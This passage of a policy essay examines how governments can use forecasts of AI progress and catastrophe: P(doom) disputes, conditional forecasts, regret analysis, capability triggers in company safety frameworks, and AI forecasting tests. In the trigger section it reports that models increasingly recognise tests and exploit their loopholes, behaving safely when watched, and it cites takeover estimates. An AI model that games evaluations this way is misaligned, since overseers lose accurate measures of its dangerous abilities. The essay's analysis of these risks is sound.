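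Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is political. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, it owes the companies it harms an explanation they can examine, and an unexplained estimate of 10 per cent is not one. Officials may also understand the figure differently from forecasters. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the term for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower.

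Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them. In the 2026 preface, they write that it is generally good to be quantitative about forecasts, and mention that Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

### What a refusal to give a number leaves out

Forecasters reply that probabilities let people see where they disagree, and sometimes where they contradict themselves. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also gives a 1 per cent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers cannot all be right, because the attack scenario alone implies a risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times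 her original estimate. Nobody could have caught the mistake if she had only called the risk "negligible" and the attack "worrying".

Repeated forecasts also show how opinion changes. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers behind the tournament, compares them to the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run since the 1960s. Repeated forecasts were also useful before the war in Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus raised their estimate of the chance of a Russian invasion from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, 13 days before it began, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. But inflation figures come out every month and the invasion question had a deadline, so those forecasts could soon be checked. Without such a check, a rising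 P(doom) could mean that the danger has grown or only that forecasters have influenced one another.

The more serious objection is that a government that refuses to use a number still has to decide. In the version of the first section's example where the harm would cost £20 billion, a government that goes by expected cost and does not build the testing laboratory is acting as if the probability were below 0.3 per cent.

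Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk of extinction from AI were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase that risk. A reader commented under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a restriction would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable default for a ban on open models, which would cost some companies a great deal. It is a weaker objection to a testing laboratory, which limits people's freedom very little. It also provides no evidence that the risk is small.

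Their argument therefore shows only that a P(doom) alone does not justify a burdensome restriction, which is a narrower claim than their title suggests.

### Disasters small enough to count

Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the *Financial Times*, asked in September 2026 whether exchanging P(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one. He points out that people also make predictions to get attention or build a reputation, and that even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. He retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

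Harford also describes a project that might make forecasts of catastrophe easier to check. Philip Tetlock, who helped run the Good Judgment Project, is part of the new Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause disasters of different sizes. These range from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Nobody can usefully score a forecast of the largest disaster, but people can check forecasts of the smaller ones against what happens, and they may learn something about the larger risks from the results.

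The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that LEAP asked people similar questions in May and June 2026. A separate survey of experts, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about 24 types of risk, assuming companies and governments carry on as they are.

| Forecast | Harm caused by AI | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
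| LEAP, median expert | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP, median expert | Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2050 | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |
| AIRO | About a billion deaths | 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| AIRO | About a billion deaths | 2050 | Under 5% |
| MIT survey, mean answer | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 types of risk |

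The last row is hard to reconcile with the first. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that their smaller disaster would happen by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens by 2050. That makes the overall chance about 0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5 per cent. If the MIT survey's 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85 per cent. The risks surely overlap, and the survey also counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. It also reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up. MIT Sloan nevertheless presented the results as proof that the risks are far above the levels society normally tolerates. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore survey figures of this kind, and they have a good case here.

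How a question defines "caused by AI" can affect a forecast more than the size of the disaster does. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a review of questions on forecasting sites, describes a question about a million deaths that received a higher probability than one about 100,000, probably because the two were worded differently. Forecasters could avoid some of this confusion by borrowing definitions from the law. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says his team defined a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some AI laws use these thresholds. Where a law requires companies to report such incidents, forecasters could also use the reports to determine whether the predicted event happened.

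Good forecasts of small disasters may still reveal little about large ones. titotal gives the example of terrorism, for which researchers have data on more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. Deadlier attacks are steadily rarer, and extending that trend to human extinction gives a 3-in-a-billion chance over the next 50 years. titotal warns against believing this figure. A modest error in the slope of the trend produces an enormous error in the result. If an attack that kills ten times as many people is ten times rarer, then one that kills ten million times as many is ten million times rarer. If each tenfold step instead makes attacks a hundred times rarer, that attack is 100 trillion times rarer. For AI, there are far fewer deaths from which to estimate a slope.

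AIRO also depends on how well AI systems can forecast. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. But the competition's questions resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that this skill may not carry over to long-range questions or to questions about AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 involves both kinds of question. AIRO's record on small disasters will be more useful than its current figures for large ones, but it will take years to build.

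### When a forecast changes what happens

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Sarma and colleagues recount how this observation became a target. The American semiconductor industry based its technology roadmaps on Moore's law, so that companies, investors and governments could plan for the same schedule. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the schedule. This made the forecast useful, but people partly made it come true, so its accuracy is poor evidence that anyone had foreseen what chips could do.

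Sociologists such as Harro van Lente, Mads Borup and Nik Brown study how expectations shape technology. Van Lente describes how a promise can become a requirement. Engineers say that something will be possible, funders put it on their agendas, and soon people who are not working on it have to explain why. The promise need not be accurate to have this effect. It brings in money and allies while people believe it, and can damage a field when they stop, as happened to AI research in Britain in the 1970s. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by 2027 could work the same way. The company used it to support its request for 50 gigawatts of electricity, and if a government builds the power stations, the forecast becomes more likely to come true.

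A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, which makes it hard to say what an honest forecaster should publish. In the original laboratory example, where the harm would cost £200 million, the government builds the laboratory if the probability of harm exceeds 0.3. Suppose that probability is 0.5 without the laboratory and 0.25 with it.

- If forecasters publish 0.5, the government builds the laboratory, the risk falls to 0.25, and the forecast is too high.
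- If they allow for this and publish 0.25, the government does not build, the risk stays at 0.5, and the forecast is too low.

If published alone, neither number can be right once the government has read it. The forecasters can avoid this by publishing both with their conditions, 0.5 without the laboratory and 0.25 with it. An official then has what she needs for the decision, and her choice doesn't make either figure wrong.

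For the largest AI risks, though, it is hard to define what would happen without any effort to prevent them. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, and climate scientists can describe a world that makes no effort to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems do what people want as an ordinary part of building a product. A forecaster can still compare two specific policies, so this reader went too far in concluding that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless. But a P(doom) given alone doesn't show how much prevention effort the forecaster assumed.

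Some evidence suggests that people who forecast AI risk expect warnings to have an effect. Three participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues lowered their estimates because public attention was growing, and some of LEAP's panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a much larger one could happen. These opinions do not show that warnings actually have this effect.

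### Do short timelines feed a race?

Critics of short timelines worry most that such forecasts push companies and countries to race. If a company expects the decisive AI systems in 2040, six extra months of safety tests hardly matter. If it expects them in 2028, and thinks that whoever builds them first will stay ahead, the same delay may leave it permanently behind. A forecast of early arrival therefore discourages caution, as long as people also believe that a lead will last.

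But the same forecast can be a reason to slow down. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) thinks that an out-of-control group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and concludes that developers should probably slow down now. The Harvard Gazette reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have also called for slower development. OpenAI has announced a pause in training its most advanced models, but it did so after safety problems had already occurred, so the pause is weak evidence about the effect of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues state that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, but they do not test the claim.

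It is difficult to test whether forecasts make companies less careful, because progress in AI both leads forecasters to predict earlier dates and makes companies compete harder. If a company cuts its safety tests a month after a famous forecast, it may be reacting to the forecast or to the same new models that inspired it. Internal records would help if they showed that managers shortened a test because of a predicted date.

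Researchers could also look for a forecast that changed without any new AI results. For example, the correction of AI 2027's timeline model moved the median by 27 months. If a company or ministry then relaxed its schedule and gave the correction as its reason, that would be good evidence that the original forecast had led it to hurry. If none reacted, that would prove little, because many readers of the original story probably never heard about the correction.

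The war games suggested in the previous section would offer a cleaner test if organisers recorded whether the teams with the short timeline cut safety tests or refused an agreement with their rivals. Organisers should also vary how long a lead is expected to last, since the argument for racing depends on that belief as well as on the timeline.

### Who gains from the forecast

Many of the people who forecast AI also build it, fund it or campaign about it, which gives them a conflict of interest. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, says in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) that people's wishes influence their predictions, and that some warnings of doom may be partly marketing. She adds that the executives who make the decisions don't carry most of the risk. She offers no data for these opinions.

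It is hard to say which way a company's commercial interest pushes its forecasts. A company that sells AI may gain from predicting rapid progress, which attracts investors. It may gain from warning of catastrophe, which makes the product sound powerful and might lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. It may also gain from playing the danger down, which keeps regulators away. Since a suspicious reader can explain any forecast by self-interest, its content alone shows little about the motive. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale warns that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", Harvard Gazette reports. That warning might be sincere or it might be marketing, but companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

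Employers also can't explain all of the disagreement, because colleagues in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions. Selection may matter more than pay, and it can produce a poor sample even when everyone in it is honest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that worry about AI draws people into forecasting. AI Digest, for example, found participants for its 2025 survey mainly through its own newsletter and its posts on X, according to Epoch AI, and they turned out to be unusually worried about AI.

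Working at an AI company can also mislead people who do not intend to exaggerate. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. A forecast based on what employees say about their own productivity could therefore be badly wrong.

To find out whether forecasts differ by employer, researchers should ask AI company employees and outsiders the same questions and publish both sets of answers. LEAP is well placed to do this because its experts include both groups. A difference would not prove bias, since employees may know about unreleased models. To test for bias, researchers would have to wait for the outcomes and see whether the employees' errors tended to favour their companies. They could also check whether people's forecasts change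 when they change employers.

Disclosing a forecaster's interests gives officials only limited help in interpreting a forecast. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The introduction to his lectures states that he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, advises the US government's main AI agency, where he used to lead safety work, and runs a research centre that is looking for a backup method of controlling AI. His board seat might lead him to understate the danger, and his research might lead him to overstate it, so an official who knows all this still cannot work out how much to adjust the figure and can only ask for his reasons and judge those.

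Disclosure works better for the tests that forecasters use. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results, including a record score on the test. The score may have been sound, but anyone who relied on it for a forecast needed to know about OpenAI's funding and access. The remedy is to keep some problems hidden from all AI developers and to have an outsider run the test.

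Independent checkers can find mistakes in code, as titotal did, and can rerun tests. They have more trouble checking data that only the companies hold, such as how much of their research AI now does. Even checkers with no financial stake in an AI company may share the forecasters' assumptions, because they may have the same friends and have read the same essays. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to overlapping social networks, so their errors are likely to be similar.

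### Which forecasts these objections reach

Reflexivity and interests are problems for all beliefs about the future, written down or not. William Dally, whose employer sold chips, told senators that the AI genie was out of the bottle. If enough people believed him, they would stop trying to control the technology. His claim could have this effect without a date or a probability. If he had given them, people could later have checked whether he was right, as they did with Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code. For most forecasts, then, these two problems are reasons to be explicit.

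An explicit forecast can make policy worse when it becomes famous. A precise date spreads more easily than a vague expectation, and AI 2027 drew a million visitors before its model was corrected. If forecasts contribute to a race to build AI, a prominent, early date could do more harm than the same belief left unstated. Forecasters who expect a large audience therefore have more reason to get their work checked before publishing and to state prominently how uncertain they are.

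False authority is a narrower problem. It hardly affects forecasts of next year's test results, because the forecasters have a track record and their new forecasts will soon be scored. It affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive more, and it is most serious for estimates of the probability of extinction, because extinction has no close precedent and the estimates rest on no tested model and can't be usefully scored.

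An official who receives a forecast probability can check whether the advice has other support without it. The case for a laboratory that tests models for biological risks would, because it also rests on experiments and on what companies have found in their own models. If the probability is the only support for advice to halt AI development for a decade, the official should send the advice back and ask for the reasons.

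## How can governments act when forecasts disagree?

Officials may have to choose a policy before experts can resolve their disagreement about the pace of AI. They can look for a policy that does tolerably well whoever is right, agree in advance to act when a particular capability appears, or ask forecasters what each policy would change. All three approaches reduce the need for an agreed date for powerful AI, but they still depend on forecasts of other things.

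### Choosing without an agreed probability

Suppose a government can wait, make reversible preparations (such as training inspectors), or regulate AI developers strictly now. The loss from each option, in invented units, depends on whether AI progresses slowly or fast.

| Option | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
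| Prepare | 15 | 40 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Regulate strictly | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

An option's regret in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best option in that scenario. If progress is fast, waiting costs 100 and the best option, strict regulation, costs 20, so waiting has a regret of 80. Preparing has the smallest maximum regret across the scenarios, and a government can work this out without assigning probabilities to them.

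Probabilities are still useful as a check. Let *q* be the probability of fast progress. The expected costs are then

- 100*q* for waiting,
- 15 + 25*q* for preparing, and
- 50 − 30*q* for regulating strictly.

Preparing is the cheapest option whenever *q* is between 0.2 and about 0.64. Two advisers who put the probability of fast progress at 25 per cent and 60 per cent should therefore both recommend preparing, and the minister does not need to decide which of them is right.

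The check matters because the regret rule ignores probability. If fast progress had a 1-in-1,000 chance, preparing would cost about 15 on average and waiting 0.1, but a government following the rule would still prepare.

The example also shows that early signs of which path AI is on are more useful than a slightly better probability. At *q* = 0.4, preparing has an expected cost of 25. A government that could learn the path before choosing would wait on the slow path and regulate on the fast one, at an expected cost of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8. Learning the path would therefore be worth up to 17. Moving the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 would be worth nothing, because the government would prepare in either case.

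### Scenarios for 2030

Real scenarios rarely come with numerical costs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that current trends are consistent with continued improvement in AI until 2030, but that progress could also plausibly slow or stop, perhaps for lack of data or energy, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. In the example, these two risks correspond to the cost of 50 for regulating when progress is slow and the cost of 100 for waiting when it is fast.

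The British government had tried a broader approach in October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. In *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, the Government Office for Science described five scenarios for 2030, which differed in what AI could do, who controlled it, how safe it was, how widely people used it and how well countries cooperated. In one scenario, powerful open models behave unpredictably. In another, tools controlled by large companies disrupt employment. A third has many moderately capable systems and widespread misuse, and a fourth has very capable systems that nobody can fully evaluate. In the last, AI falls short of expectations.

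The British scenarios were useful even without probabilities, because a minister who thinks only about the speed of AI progress may overlook the difference between a powerful system that one company controls and one that anyone can download. But scenarios go out of date. AI has already surpassed the abilities imagined in the disappointing scenario, though adoption could still prove as patchy as that scenario described. Planners need forecasts to decide which scenarios to drop and which to add.

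Sarma and colleagues go a step further and sort policies by how much they depend on timelines:

| Policy | Dependence on timelines |
|---|---|
| Technical experts in government, capacity to test AI, tracking of trends, international forums | Worth having on any timeline |
| Support for research, training and computing infrastructure | Should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and restarting is costly |
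| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Assume short timelines |
| Waiting to see what happens to workers | Assumes long timelines |

The second row of their table overstates the case for infrastructure, because Anthropic's argument for 50 gigawatts of electricity by 2027 depended largely on powerful AI arriving soon. Training researchers is a safer investment, since they can work on whatever kind of AI succeeds.

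Sarma and colleagues add a caveat to the last row, because support for workers takes years to set up. If AI automated office work in two years, a government that had only watched the unemployment figures would know about the problem but have no support ready.

### Acting when a capability appears

People who expect dangerous AI in 2028 may agree with people who expect it in 2045 on what to do when it arrives. They can write that agreement into a rule with a trigger, a condition that requires a specific response once it is met. Many AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The compute thresholds in AI laws are also triggers, but they are based on the size of a training run rather than what the model can do.

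A trigger needs a forecast because governments take time to act. Suppose officials want a new rule in force by the time AI can complete software projects that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 hours, and need 12 months to put it in place. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, they must start when it reaches

167 / 2^(12/*d*) hours.

The trigger is about 51 hours if the doubling time is seven months, and about 23 hours if it is 4.2 months. If officials choose 51 hours because they expect the slower pace, but the faster pace continues, they will have only seven months and the rule will arrive about five months late. Both triggers also exceed the 16 hours beyond which METR's measurements are unreliable, so at present nobody could tell when AI had reached either one.

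Tests can miss a capability as well. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Suppose a government gives a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Its test detects the ability four times in five and raises a false alarm one time in ten. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous anyway is

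(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5 per cent.

If the model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, so that the test detects the ability only 40 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 14 per cent. When the possible losses are enormous, neither figure is low enough to justify dropping a safeguard.

Some companies have responded by reversing the burden of proof. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This approach brings in safeguards earlier than waiting for proof of danger would, and it gives developers a reason to improve their tests. It also produces more false alarms. The laboratory trial described earlier found no clear benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, which suggests that some of the 2025 alarms may have been false.

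Officials also have to agree on what they are measuring. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise any plan based on long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company approved, but people still chose what to work on. Officials could therefore disagree about whether this threshold had been passed or was still far away.

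Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires" because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached hundreds of millions of users without causing dramatic changes in policy. They would instead use triggers to start a reassessment. But a reassessment without a deadline is easy to postpone. A law could require the minister to choose a response within 60 days of the trigger and publish her reasons, without prescribing what the response should be.

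### When a trigger comes close

OpenAI reached one of its own triggers for safeguards on 5 February 2026. Its safety framework requires safeguards before release for models with a "High" level of dangerous capability, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level. For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The model released that day was the first that OpenAI treated as High in this area, which it did as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

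On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity risk for its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named it the company's first Critical model. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model but reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

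The trigger clearly changed what OpenAI did, but the company set the threshold, decided when the model had reached it, and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. The first Critical model also came only about seven months after the first High one, so a government that had started drafting a law in February would very probably still have been drafting it in September.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped this trigger from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This condition is defensible, since a company that stops while an equally advanced rival continues may achieve little. But a company can rewrite a voluntary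 trigger when keeping to it becomes expensive, so a government should not rely on one as its main protection. The new condition also makes the decision to pause depend on a forecast again, because Anthropic has to judge how far behind its competitors are and how long they will stay there.

Governments sometimes act without a trigger. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028 and 50 per cent by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This was an export control on particular users, so it may not count as a restriction on release, but most of the panel probably didn't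 expect a measure so close to one so soon. A published trigger would have given companies and allied governments some warning.

### "If the policy passes" and "because the policy passes"

A minister considering a pause in AI training wants to know what the pause would change. She might ask forecasters how likely a disaster is if the pause becomes law and how likely it is if it doesn't. These conditional forecasts can mislead her even if they are accurate.

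In an example from *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 about an American law to pause the training of the most advanced models before the end of 2026, and about an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion. The model estimated a 62 per cent chance of disaster if the law passed and 8 per cent if it did not. It gave the law only a 1.5 per cent chance of passing. Its explanation was that Congress would probably act so suddenly only after some terrible shock, which would also make a disaster likely. The higher estimate was not based on a pause causing disasters.

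In an invented example of how large this effect can be, a pause halves the risk of disaster in each of 1,000 possible futures, but legislators are far more likely to enact a pause after a shock.

| | Futures | Disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, pause passes | 50 | 20 |
| Shock, no pause | 50 | 40 |
| No shock, pause passes | 20 | 1 |
| No shock, no pause | 880 | 88 |

There would be 85 disasters if legislators passed the pause in all 1,000 futures, and 170 if they never passed it. The minister needs this comparison, and she can get it from the table because the table separates futures with a shock from those without. Disasters happen in 21 of the 70 futures with a pause, or 30 per cent, and in 128 of the 930 without one, or 14 per cent. A forecaster who reports only those two percentages leaves out the information she needs and makes the pause appear to double the risk.

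The advice to publish two forecasts for the testing laboratory, 0.5 without it and 0.25 with it, likewise works only if the forecasters estimate the effect of the laboratory itself.

FutureSearch gets closer to a causal answer by telling its AI forecaster to imagine advising the person about to decide. It believes this works when a single known person gives the forecaster the full context, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the choice. The method fits a minister deciding whether to approve a grant this month, but not a bill before a legislature, because the bill's passage depends on hundreds of people and reveals a lot about the world. FutureSearch sells these forecasts, and its evidence for the method is mainly that the AI's written reasoning looks sensible.

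### What economists expect from six policies

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants estimated how each of six policies would affect the American economy, first if events unfolded as they expected and then if AI progress were "rapid", with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Karger and colleagues told them to judge each policy in isolation and to ignore the conditions under which the government might adopt it.

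The table gives the economists' median estimates for 2030, in percentage points. Where the two AI assumptions produced different answers, it gives both.

| Policy | Effect on yearly growth | Effect on share of adults in the labour force | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.1 to +0.2 | +0.5 to +1 | 72% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62% | 64% |
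| Large federal programme of AI research and infrastructure | +0.2 to +0.3 | 0 | 56% | 45% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 | 37% | 48% |
| Tax on heavy AI electricity use | 0 | 0 | 31% | 55% |
| Guaranteed federal job | 0 | +1 to +2 | 14% | 57% |

The instruction to judge policies in isolation mattered because some participants thought that a basic income would become inevitable if AI advanced rapidly. If Karger and colleagues had asked what the economy would look like if a basic income passed, these participants would have described a country where AI had already taken many jobs, and their answers would have made the policy look worse.

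The estimates did not determine which policies people supported. Economists expected the job guarantee to bring the most people into the labour force, yet they liked it least. Most of them favoured better unemployment insurance, although they expected it to affect neither measure. They evidently cared about other things, such as cost or protecting people from hardship. Most of the forecasts also cannot be scored. Economists gave even the most likely of the six policies only a 15 per cent chance of adoption by the end of 2026, and if the government did adopt one, nobody could observe how the economy would have done without it.

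In part of the survey, economists did make forecasts that depend on the pace of AI progress. Their median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 is 55 per cent if progress is rapid and 59.2 per cent if it is slow. Karger and colleagues equate the gap to about 10 million lost jobs. They acknowledge that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so AI might not cause the whole gap.

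The survey also suggests that governments should use wages and employment, rather than an AI test score, as triggers for expanding support for workers. Most of the variation in the economists' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty. The remaining disagreement was mainly about how AI would affect the economy at a given level of capability. For growth in 2030, this disagreement accounted for 16 per cent of the total variation, while disagreement about the pace of AI accounted for only 0.3 per cent. The scenarios combined software with robotics, so some economists may have imagined different machines under the same label, but the difference between the two figures is large.

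### The Metaculus workshop

In May 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried to use conditional forecasts to find the policies that would most reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. About 20 forecasters and specialists worked on this for two days. They began with four stories about 2030, ranging from an enforced limit on AI to human extinction, and wrote questions about the main developments in them. Only five or six people answered each question.

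The participants worried that programs built on language models might repeatedly improve themselves. They put the chance of this at 90 per cent without restrictions on how such programs could call the underlying model, and 67 per cent with them. If the restrictions cause the whole difference, each 10-point increase in the chance of restrictions cuts the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points. Metaculus read the numbers this way when it called the policy potentially high-impact. But participants also thought that governments were more likely to act after an accident. They gave American limits on computing power a 30 per cent chance by 2025 if a moderate AI disaster happened first, and 10 per cent otherwise. The true benefit of restrictions could be larger than 23 points if they tend to follow accidents, or smaller if they tend to pass where developers are already careful.

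Some of the workshop's simpler forecasts have since resolved, and they were too cautious. Participants gave a 15 per cent chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026, and President Biden's executive order did so within months. They gave a 45 per cent chance that open models would match GPT-4 by 2027, and DeepSeek-V3 had done so by the end of 2024. Two questions are too few to judge forecasters by, but the same handful of people also compared two policies, which takes much finer judgement than either question did.

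### Can AI systems answer conditional questions?

People find conditional questions tedious, especially in large numbers, but AI systems could answer thousands cheaply. One proposal is to ask for a separate forecast under every combination of the factors that might obscure cause and effect. With ten true-or-false factors, this takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something similar, but that nobody has studied how well it works.

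AI systems have become good at ordinary forecasting questions, though how good is disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new models with human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that on questions taken from prediction markets, no forecaster in ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of tests on Metaculus, still puts professional forecasters ahead.

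Conditional questions seem to be harder for AI systems. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the idea of a condition. Its researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. But Claude Opus 5 clearly understood the condition in FutureSearch's example. The problem was the question itself, so a better forecaster would have given the minister an equally misleading answer.

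In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight, to compare outcomes with and without a change. They save a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report on it. They can then copy the game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play both versions to the end. The difference between the two outcomes shows what the change did in that game.

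In Lee and colleagues' comparison, all nine models were more accurate on average when told about the change. As a check, the researchers gave one model a conditional question with no real change in it, and its accuracy hardly moved. This suggests that the models were responding to the change rather than to the word "if". The demonstration covered only two kinds of change, and the game's computer players follow fixed rules, unlike legislators and companies.

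The ordinary questions in the same test are a further reason for caution. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 when they predicted 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 per cent. Even in a simple world with a complete report, these models could not usefully predict yes-or-no events far into the future. An official could reasonably use an AI system to list the ways a policy might fail or to find contradictions in an adviser's numbers, but should not yet choose between two laws because the system gave one of them a better conditional forecast.

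### If the shortest timelines are right

People who expect powerful AI very soon object that robust plans may be too slow or too weak to help. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this objection. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and many of the preparations the RAND study recommends would not be ready by then.

The opening example put the cost of preparing under fast progress at 40 because it assumed that the preparations worked. If the inspectors are still in training when the country needs them, the cost might be 70. Preparing would then have a largest regret of 50, the same as strict regulation, and would have the lowest expected cost only if the probability of fast progress were between 0.33 and 0.41. If preparing cost more than 76 under fast progress, it would not have the lowest expected cost at any probability. A policy that looks robust may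 therefore depend heavily on a forecast of how long it will take to work.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should start now and prioritize whatever they can do quickly. To do this, officials need a completion date as well as a budget for each preparation. A testing laboratory that opens in the spring of 2028 helps only if the danger arrives after that. Once passed, a law that lets a regulator hold back a dangerous model only after a trigger is reached could work within days. Legislators may hesitate to create such a power before they need it, and a future government could misuse it. An expiry date would limit the risk of misuse, and would also help with preparations that prove harder to undo than their designers promised.

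Faster preparation still will not satisfy everyone. Even if every inspector is ready on time, someone who gives fast progress an 80 per cent chance expects preparing to cost 35 and strict regulation to cost 26. Given her beliefs, she is right to reject the compromise. To answer her, a government has to dispute the probability or the costs.
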